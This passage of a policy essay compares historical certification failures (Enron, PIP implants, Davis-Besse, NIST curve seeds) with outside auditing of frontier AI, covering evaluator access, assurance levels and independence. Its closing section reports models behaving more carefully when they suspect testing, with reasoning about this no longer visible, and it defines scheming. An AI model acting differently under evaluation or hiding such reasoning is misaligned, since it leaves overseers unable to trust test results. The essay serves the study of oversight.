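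Andersen had collapsed by then, after it was convicted of destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Andersen's collapse shows that a real threat of ruin can fail to keep an auditor honest. AI evaluators should take the ban on consulting seriously while their field is young. A firm that advises a developer on how to build safeguards and then certifies them is in Andersen's position, even if the advice brings in only a small part of its income.

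### PIP: good paperwork and fraudulent implants

Andersen made poor use of its access, whereas TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, hardly looked at the breast implants it approved for the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP needed a CE mark to sell its implants in Europe. Because implants are high-risk products, an approved outside body had to check the design file and PIP's quality control system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in 1997 and paid its fees.

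For about a decade, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. It bought some of the approved gel, which kept its purchasing records plausible. Its staff hid the evidence before inspections, which was easy because TÜV Rheinland always announced its visits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and never examined the company's business records or had any implants tested. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants.

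The checks were almost useless for detecting this kind of fraud. An honest company and a careful fraudster would both have had tidy files and a clean factory on the day of an announced visit, so they were about equally likely to pass. Any competent laboratory could have learned much more about what was in the implants by cutting one open and analysing the gel.

The US Food and Drug Administration had inspected the same factory in 2000, because PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice and listed them in a public warning letter. The letter concerned a different product and didn't mention industrial silicone, but it would have given a European surgeon who read it a reason to doubt PIP despite the company's valid CE mark. The warning letter and the CE mark coexisted for ten years, and apparently nobody responsible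 for acting on them compared the two.

French surgeons reported that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. The French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, discovered the fraud within days and took the implants off the market. A British expert group later estimated that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, although it found no evidence that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder went to prison. The certifier had missed a fraud that lasted about ten years, and the fraud was exposed because implants failed inside patients and their doctors shared what they had seen.

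Courts disagreed about who should answer for the certificate. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that European law required certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while French appeal judges found in 2021 that it had been negligent. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, as the certifier has always maintained, but patients had relied on the mark to protect them from such a manufacturer.

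European law now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. For frontier AI, the equivalent of testing a sample is to confirm that the model serving customers is the one the auditor tested, with the same safeguards running. Auditors could check this at random times without warning. If they rely on the developer's own description of its safeguards, they will approve honest and dishonest developers alike.

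### Why Underwriters Laboratories lasted

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, just as Enron paid Andersen and PIP paid TÜV Rheinland. Yet UL has kept a good reputation for more than a century, which would be hard to explain if client payment always ruined a certifier.

UL began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers were losing money on buildings with bad electrical wiring. They financed a small laboratory run by the engineer William Merrill to find out which products caused fires. The insurers were the first customers for its verdicts, and they gained nothing from lenient tests because they had to pay for the fires when a verdict was wrong. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, but by then insurers, retailers and local building inspectors used UL's mark to decide which products to accept.

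Retailers and insurers give UL a reason to be strict that Andersen lacked. Manufacturers want UL's mark because retailers refuse to stock products without it, and retailers would stop asking for it if marked products kept catching fire. Enron's investors may have wanted a strict auditor, but they didn't choose the auditor and could hardly tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Retailers and insurers deal with enough products to compare failures across brands.

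UL's tests also help because they follow public standards, which set out how to heat, overload or drop a product and what counts as a failure. A rival laboratory can buy the same kettle in a shop and repeat the test, so a false pass is fairly easy to expose. UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced, usually several times a year, to check that goods on the production line match the sample that passed. TÜV Rheinland did not test PIP's products or visit its factory unannounced.

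The hoverboard fires of 2015 and 2016 show how a certifier, a regulator and retailers can work together. Hoverboards had become a popular present, and dozens caught fire, mostly because of their batteries. No standard covered the complete product. UL published one within a few months, the American consumer safety regulator told sellers that boards should meet it, and large retailers dropped those that didn't. This case suggests that a standard can appear quickly once a failure is visible and somebody with buying power insists on it, which bears on AI companies' frequent objection that their field moves too fast for standards. However, a battery is far easier to test than a model.

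UL has also made serious mistakes. Federal Pacific Electric's circuit breakers went into millions of American homes with UL's mark. In 1980 the company's new owner reported that Federal Pacific had obtained many of its UL listings by deception, such as cheating in the tests. Homeowners had no way to notice, because a breaker that fails to trip looks like a working one until there is a fault. The new owner found the fraud because it had just bought the business and had full access to the records.

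AI safeguards are more like circuit breakers than kettles, because users see them fail only in the rare cases when they are needed. UL's method would suit narrower claims about AI, such as whether a model refuses a defined set of requests. An insurer would learn little from it about dangers for which nobody has written a test. UL's reputation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there is no good public estimate of its false-pass rate. People infer its reliability from how long the mark has lasted and how rarely appliances catch fire, but better materials, building codes and manufacturers' fear of lawsuits also help prevent fires.

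### INPO and the hole at Davis-Besse

The American nuclear industry has relied for over 40 years on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a certifier that tells the public almost nothing about individual plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence. The electricity companies founded INPO by the end of that year, and they finance it through membership fees.

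About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of around 20 people, including experienced staff from other plants. For roughly two weeks they watch operators at work, read records and interview employees. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company's executives receive the grade, and at a closed annual meeting chief executives hear how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and considers them when setting premiums. It insures only INPO members. The public does not see the grades or the reports.

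The operators pay for their own inspections, but none of them can hire a milder inspector. The fees work somewhat like the central pool in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Operators also have an unusual reason to want each other inspected strictly. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them hostages of each other, because a serious accident at any plant could close them all. An executive who might disregard a regulator's fine has to explain a bad grade to people whose business the plant endangers.

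INPO defends the secrecy by arguing that operators will describe their mistakes candidly to visiting colleagues, but would call a lawyer first if a newspaper could print their answers. An advocacy group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's government regulator, to release its copies of INPO reports. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, holding that the NRC could keep confidential any information that the industry had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. O'Neill's worry about officials who write blandly for public readers supports INPO's argument.

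INPO, a private body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter, and its top executives soon left. The letter seems to have mattered, but only after the NRC, a public regulator with the power to close plants, had acted. INPO's grades probably work as well as they do because executives know that the NRC may intervene next.

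The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a harder test. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a hole beside it about the size of an American football. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a steel lining about 0.3 inches thick remained there, and it was designed to resist corrosion, not to contain the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped into the building around the reactor, and the plant's emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

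The corrosion had been under way for several years, so INPO's teams must have visited at least once while the hole was growing, but they did not get the plant to find it. A visitor could have followed up on the signs. Rust kept clogging air filters, which workers changed far more often than usual, and a photograph from 2000 shows red-brown deposits running down from the top of the vessel. Managers treated each of these as a maintenance problem. INPO's teams rely on watching people work and asking them questions, so they ought to be good at noticing when staff have grown used to warning signs.

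The public regulator did no better. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced that decision. In 2006 the owner paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the NRC. Deception therefore contributed to the inspectors' failure, as it did at PIP.

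Outsiders can reconstruct the NRC's mistakes in detail because its correspondence, inspection reports and internal inquiry are public, but they can't reconstruct INPO's because its evaluations are confidential. Its last report before the discovery may have clearly warned the executives, who then ignored it, or it may have praised the plant. Knowing which is important for judging whether confidential grades work. INPO later had all American plants study the event and paid more attention to safety culture. Its supporters take this as a sign that it learns from mistakes, which may be true, though the public has to rely on the industry's account.

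The industry's overall record is good. American plants ran at under 60% of their capacity on average around 1980 and at about 90% in the 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, and none has had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement, since the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and stronger companies bought many of the weaker plants. A plant can also be close to disaster while the industry average is good, as Davis-Besse was.

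AI companies, like nuclear operators, could have a stake in each other's safety if one catastrophe would bring severe restrictions on all of them. But AI lacks two other conditions that supported INPO. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded it, so they lost little by showing colleagues their worst problems, whereas AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods. And no insurer can yet charge every frontier developer more for a bad grade. Without these two conditions or a strong regulator behind it, an AI version of INPO would resemble the original mainly in its secrecy.

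### The seeds nobody explained

In each of these cases, people wondered whether a certifier had missed something. A set of American encryption standards had the opposite problem. The standards were sound, as far as anyone can tell, but the authority behind them gave no reasons, and many people assumed they were unsound.

In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use for digital signatures and secure connections. Five of them, including the most widely used, have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated modulo a large prime number, and their security depends partly on b. Almost any b should be safe, but someone who knew of a rare kind of weak curve could in principle choose b to produce one. To guard against this, the procedure put an arbitrary starting number, the seed, through a scrambling function and derived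 b from the result. This prevented anyone from picking b directly, but they could still try different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had supplied the seeds for the NIST curves. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), it gave "no explanation or justification". People had some reason to distrust the NSA, because it had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, reports that concern grew after Edward Snowden's leaks and held back adoption of the curves. In 2014 a leading cryptographer asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds. Solinas remembered making them by scrambling a joke sentence, something about a raise for Bob and Jerry, but he couldn't remember its wording.

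Solinas died in early 2023. That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for recovering the sentences in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. The prize was $12,288, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock, not from sentences. The seed for P-256, one of the best-known curves, dates from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

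In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result by writing his own version of the procedure. He also calculated that the NSA would have had about a billion options if it had been free to choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each second produced. That is far too few to aim at a small class of weak curves. Under the best-known theory of a rigged seed, the agency would have needed 70 bits of freedom, or about a thousand billion billion options.

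The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the omissions. He allowed for them in his calculation, so they don't revive the theory. An incomplete explanation of a past decision can still settle the matter if it shows that the room left for manipulation is too small.

Specialists and non-specialists had drawn different conclusions from the NSA's silence. According to Valsorda, practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to know of a weakness that had escaped more than 15 years of public research, and Valsorda finds their argument convincing. The conspiracy theories appealed mainly to non-specialists, who could not weigh that argument but could easily understand that a spy agency refused to explain some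 numbers. Both groups reasoned fairly sensibly from the information they had. By Goldman's criteria, a novice should discount an expert who has a motive to deceive, a record of deception and no answer to a simple question.

In 1997 the NSA could easily have shown how it chose the seeds. It could have published the program and the times, or taken the seeds from the digits of pi, which nobody could have tampered with. By the time anyone asked, the man who knew had forgotten. AI developers make similar choices every week, such as where to set a threshold for dangerous capability or which test questions to leave out. Writing a dated note of the reason, kept by someone outside the company if it can't be public, would take little effort now, and the reason might be impossible to reconstruct in 20 years.

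NIST chose its main encryption method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), very differently. It announced the plan in January 1997, the same year the NSA was generating seeds, and invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher. Designers had to explain where any constants in their designs came from, to help rule out hidden trapdoors. Fifteen candidates entered. Cryptographers attacked one another's designs over two years and three public conferences, and broke one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the list to five in 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

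Few users of AES could follow this mathematics, but they could see that skilled rivals had strong reasons to look for a flaw in Rijndael and had not found one. Researchers at the last conference voted 86 to 10 in favour of Rijndael, which came from outside the American government. The NSA also reviewed the finalists, but this caused little alarm because so many others had reviewed them too. AES is still in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a better attack on a weakened version with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack doesn't affect real systems.

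Open selection also has drawbacks. The process took almost five years from the announcement to the final standard and relied on much unpaid expert work. Open selection suits ciphers because they are meant to stay secure even when an attacker knows everything except the key. Some AI safeguards would become weaker if their designers published every detail, and developers replace their models in less time than NIST took to hold its conferences. Developers could more easily copy the handling of constants, by stating where their own numbers come from. An open contest might also work for methods of testing AI, because they last longer than any one model.

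### The cases side by side

| Case | Certifier, and who paid | What the certifier could see | What the public saw | Who found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing staff acting for the FAA, paid by Boeing | Nearly everything, though the FAA saw much less | The approval, and nothing about MCAS | Crash investigators, whistleblowers and Congress |
| Enron | Arthur Andersen, paid by Enron | The books, and deals it had advised on | A standard opinion and obscure notes | An investor, a journalist and an Enron executive |
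| PIP | TÜV Rheinland, paid by PIP | Files, and the factory on announced days | The CE mark | Surgeons, then the French regulator |
| Underwriters Laboratories | UL, paid by manufacturers | Samples, and factories without notice | The mark and the test standards | For Federal Pacific, the company's new owner |
| Davis-Besse | INPO, paid by all operators together | The plant, its records and its staff | Nothing from INPO | Repair workers |
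| Elliptic curves | The NSA and NIST, paid by the government | The NSA knew how it had made the seeds | The curves and seeds, without reasons | Anthropic, with Valsorda checking |
| AES | NIST and volunteer cryptographers | Everything | Everything | Rival designers, who broke weak candidates |

In all four disasters and near misses, and at Federal Pacific, someone other than the certifier found the problem. It was usually someone with a stake in finding it, such as an investor betting against the shares or a surgeon whose patients were suffering. Most of these people could see the product or its results for themselves. Almost nobody outside a developer can see how well a safeguard against rare misuse works, so AI certifiers will have fewer people to correct them.

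A single case can refute a sweeping claim. UL's record makes it hard to maintain that a certifier paid by its clients must become unreliable, and credit ratings had already cast some doubt on that. Andersen's failure disproves the idea that deep access is sufficient. But these seven cases can't show how often any of these arrangements fails, because they were chosen for being famous. Crashes and bankruptcies produce hearings and archives, while a certifier that quietly persuades a company to fix a design leaves little public record.

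Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In one survey, 39% of Boeing's representatives reported undue pressure, but we don't know what the same survey would have found at another manufacturer or at Boeing ten years earlier. If the usual figure is 35%, the survey was hardly a warning about the MAX. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland checked many other manufacturers under the same weak rules, and most of them were presumably honest. If 99% of applicants deserved approval, a certifier that approved everyone would be right 99% of the time, and its record would look excellent until a bad approval came to light.

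The successes have the same weakness, since UL and INPO count as successes mainly because they have survived and no disaster has discredited them. Both also had a failure that came out only by luck or through someone else's work. A fairer study would start with a list of certificates made before anyone knew how the products would turn out, and follow every one. Registers of recalled medical devices and electrical goods would make that possible in older industries. Too few audits of frontier AI have been completed for such a study yet.

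## What outside evaluators of frontier AI have been able to see, publish and detect

The outside examinations of frontier AI completed so far are too few and too varied to support an estimate of the false-pass rate, but they show what evaluators have been able to see. In 2026, at least one evaluator had much deeper access to a developer than outsiders had usually been given, but it could publish only part of what it learned.

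### Who does the work

A few specialised organisations do most of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how much models can do by themselves, including how much they speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and builds tools for overseeing them. SecureBio covers biology.

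Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release, with the developers' consent. Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that published shared guidance for evaluators in July 2026. The guidance, *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), does not cover tests of safeguards or of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). Those are probably the tests for which an insurer would most want a common standard.

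Anyone can test a public AI product without permission, but no outsider can test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards off, unless the developer agrees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, since this leaves out government institutes and independent tests of public products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with them. Legislators are still starting to rely on evaluators. According to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California now has laws that set standards for evaluators and create a register of them.

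### What evaluators usually get

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few got a model early, and nearly all of those had black-box access, meaning they could send the model requests and read its replies but not look inside it. Some government institutes had also seen models' written reasoning and internal documents. Evaluators worked under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them.

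Each examination also covered a system at only one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. Few evaluators looked at how a company made decisions or whether its staff felt free to object, so even evaluators who could have found a dangerous ability in a model would probably have missed the kind of pressure that Boeing's safety representatives reported.

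Outside evaluators also have little time. SecureBio had 22 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release, and spent part of them testing a replacement variant. The work has also become harder. OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside evaluations that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot, asking a question and judging the answer, whereas today's models use tools and keep track of information across many steps. A tester who gives the model poor tools, or too little time to use them, may wrongly conclude that it can't do a task.

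SecureBio publishes the terms on which it works. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. It says in its public report if its access was inadequate. It keeps some test tasks private and compares the model's scores on them with its scores on tasks that others have seen, to help detect whether tasks have leaked. It reports only summary statistics, because a developer that knew which tasks its model had failed could train the model on them. For some engagements it asks the company to cover its costs, but the payment never depends on the result.

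Before SecureBio publishes a report, the developer may identify confidential business information for redaction. The developer has no authority to remove an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. A non-expert can understand these terms and could ask another evaluator whether it works the same way.

### What a pass means at each assurance level

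Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels to show how much an auditor could have missed. The first three columns of the table summarise their description, including cost estimates they call very uncertain.

The last column comes from an invented example. Suppose 70 of 100 safety claims are sound. Of the other 30, 12 have flaws that standard tests reveal, 12 involve no concealment but rest on policies the company doesn't follow in practice, four involve ordinary concealment and two involve sophisticated deception. In the example, auditors at every level pass 95% of sound claims. They catch 90% of the flaws of the kinds they can detect at their level, and none of the others.

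| Level, time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Belief after a pass, from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: a few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | 0.78 |
| 2, moderate: months, $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; test logs, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in anything not sampled; secret training; sophisticated fraud | 0.89 |
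| 3, high: several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, training data and major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | 0.93 |
| 4, very high: continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | 0.96 |

At level 1, an insurer may conclude that competent outsiders ran the usual tests on one product and found no glaring problems. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which an auditor has found no evidence, after three weeks, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding might support a short-term policy on a product whose failures would do limited harm. It gives a legislator almost no reason to trust the company's other systems. Developers also run research models, previews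 for partners and versions built for single customers, and these may have weaker safeguards than the model the auditor saw.

A pass at level 2 means that the auditor has repeated some of the company's tests, read the records of the release decision and checked that the deployed model is the audited one. A reader can infer that the company did what it said it did in the areas examined, assuming it was not actively deceiving the auditor. Andersen's work at Enron is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

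Levels 3 and 4 are for readers who won't make that assumption. Level 3 would catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. They intend level 4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

The value of a low-level pass therefore depends on what the reader fears. Someone who thinks a developer is careless but honest can learn a good deal from level 2. But if all 30 unsound claims in the example had involved concealment, a pass at either of the lower levels would have been worthless.

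### Why the scale stopped at one

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the best current audits reached level 1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first to do so. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

The upper levels need technology as well as goodwill. To rule out deception, an auditor has to show that no undisclosed model exists, which is much harder than examining the models the company presents. The main proposal is compute accounting, which tracks what all of a company's computing power was used for, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. The company could falsify ordinary records, so the auditor would need tamper-evident logs and, at level 4, chips that can prove what they have been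 running. Brundage and colleagues also include destructively testing sample chips, in case someone has altered the hardware.

Most of this doesn't yet exist in usable form. Anthropic and Britain's institute have tried out a way for each side to protect its secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems not in production. Level 3 would also require several accredited auditors, engaged for years and paid by someone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

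Several people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote this scheme, and those organizations could gain business if companies bought more audits. The scheme's forecasts therefore deserve more doubt than its account of what auditors cannot do, which is more credible because it goes against the organizations' interest.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing examination of 2026 concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve much faster than expected may have less time to prepare for dangerous ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of the examination. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal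 data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index of test scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were.

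Few people will have seen this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, began by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a headline, but a legislator who read only the opening would not know that 1.3 times as quickly was also quite plausible.

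Specialists could not check the estimate properly either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors develop AI faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

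The table lets a non-expert see roughly how much of the argument is missing, but not whether METR interpreted the missing part well. METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read the same files and arrived at 1.5.

METR's access revealed information that outsiders could not have found in public documents. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the same report, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested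 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An auditor who checked only whether the public sentence was literally true might have passed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though it will presumably want Anthropic to invite it back, so the review is some of the best evidence available that an AI evaluator's verdict can depend on what it finds.

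The visit resembles a level 2 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, in its length and its access to staff and records. But it covered only the pace of research and one section of a risk report, so it is not a level 2 pass for Anthropic's safeguards or security. An insurer who treated it as one would be making the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

### The evaluators' own standard

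METR and SecureBio both report against AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

AEF-1 covers whether evaluators had enough access and resources, controlled their own analysis, described their methods and protected sensitive information. For independence, it also requires that the developer has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest. A checklist at the end turns these conditions into questions that a non-expert can mostly follow.

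The sharpest criticism comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, whose *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and through people who move between companies, charities and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* goes through AEF-1 clause by clause. The checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors, but not a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract or a pending job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

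During METR's work at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. METR's checklist correctly recorded "No" under simultaneous employment, so someone who read only that answer would have missed the talks. METR did disclose them, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures.

AEF-1 also has no express rule against control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

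These examples show that an evaluator can meet the standard and still have an obvious reason to please somebody. They don't show that any evaluator changed a finding, but nobody has yet run a check on AI evaluators comparable to the one in Gujarat, where pollution auditors also looked respectable until researchers rechecked their readings.

Bak-Coleman's hardest point is about future access, a problem no disclosure form can solve. An evaluator that refuses all payment still needs the developer to let it in next time. A nonprofit evaluator depends on future access much as a rating agency depends on future fees. Without access, it has little to report and probably even less to show its donors. Guaranteeing several visits in advance would help, because the developer could not end the evaluator's access after one unwelcome report.

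Shortly after developers called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, many of them evaluators. The signatories ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company. They also ask developers to admit several organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. Sharing these differences would probably help outsiders most, because outsiders can notice when evaluators disagree.

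Evaluators who work inside a company risk growing too close to its staff. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the staff almost as friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to get that access without some of this closeness. Rotating the evaluators would help, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

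Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more concerned with whether anyone will act on the results. Developers have promised evaluators employee-like access, but Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the teams are too small or their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims and report publicly on each one, which would at least show readers which claims nobody had checked.

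### How much developers publish themselves

Checking an evaluator's work requires published evidence, and developers publish less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third in a yearly series, scores the companies that build general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, and it also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some established companies' scores also fell sharply. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, which seems too much for the new criteria alone to explain, since companies that wanted to score well could still do so.

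The 13 companies' transparency scores clustered around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford, 2025). IBM, which doesn't build the most capable models, came first. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index team had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

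The index measures how much a company publishes, so a high score is not evidence that its models are safe or that what it publishes is true. It covers topics such as training data and economic impact as well as risk. The models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are long out of date.

Its most useful finding for someone choosing between disclosure and certification is probably that companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used for training. An auditor at the upper assurance levels would need those records to rule out a hidden model. The public is unlikely to get them, so any outside check of them will have to come from a certifier.

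### Models that behave differently under test

Even if evaluators had perfect access, a model may respond differently because it detects that it is being tested. This problem does not arise in testing simple products such as kettles.

Krywko describes an experiment, reported by Transluce in August 2026, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who was asking. The effects were small on average, but models that believed they were dealing with an employee of an AI company tended to answer more carefully, and they reasoned longer and more critically. Some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the person. Steinhardt told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible", and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

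Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise.

The 96% figure doesn't show whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour, or how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. How much the suspicion matters depends on both. A shop assistant who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper, for example, may serve that customer no better than any other.

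Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during an evaluation, the evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.18%. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary work, the real rate there will be about 1.9%, nearly 11 times as high. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate. If the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary work, the evaluation result is accurate for as long as that remains true.

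Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations doesn't let evaluators anticipate problems. Both seem right. Sampling real use can show whether a test result holds for common behaviour, but it would reveal a rare, catastrophic action only after the model had taken it.

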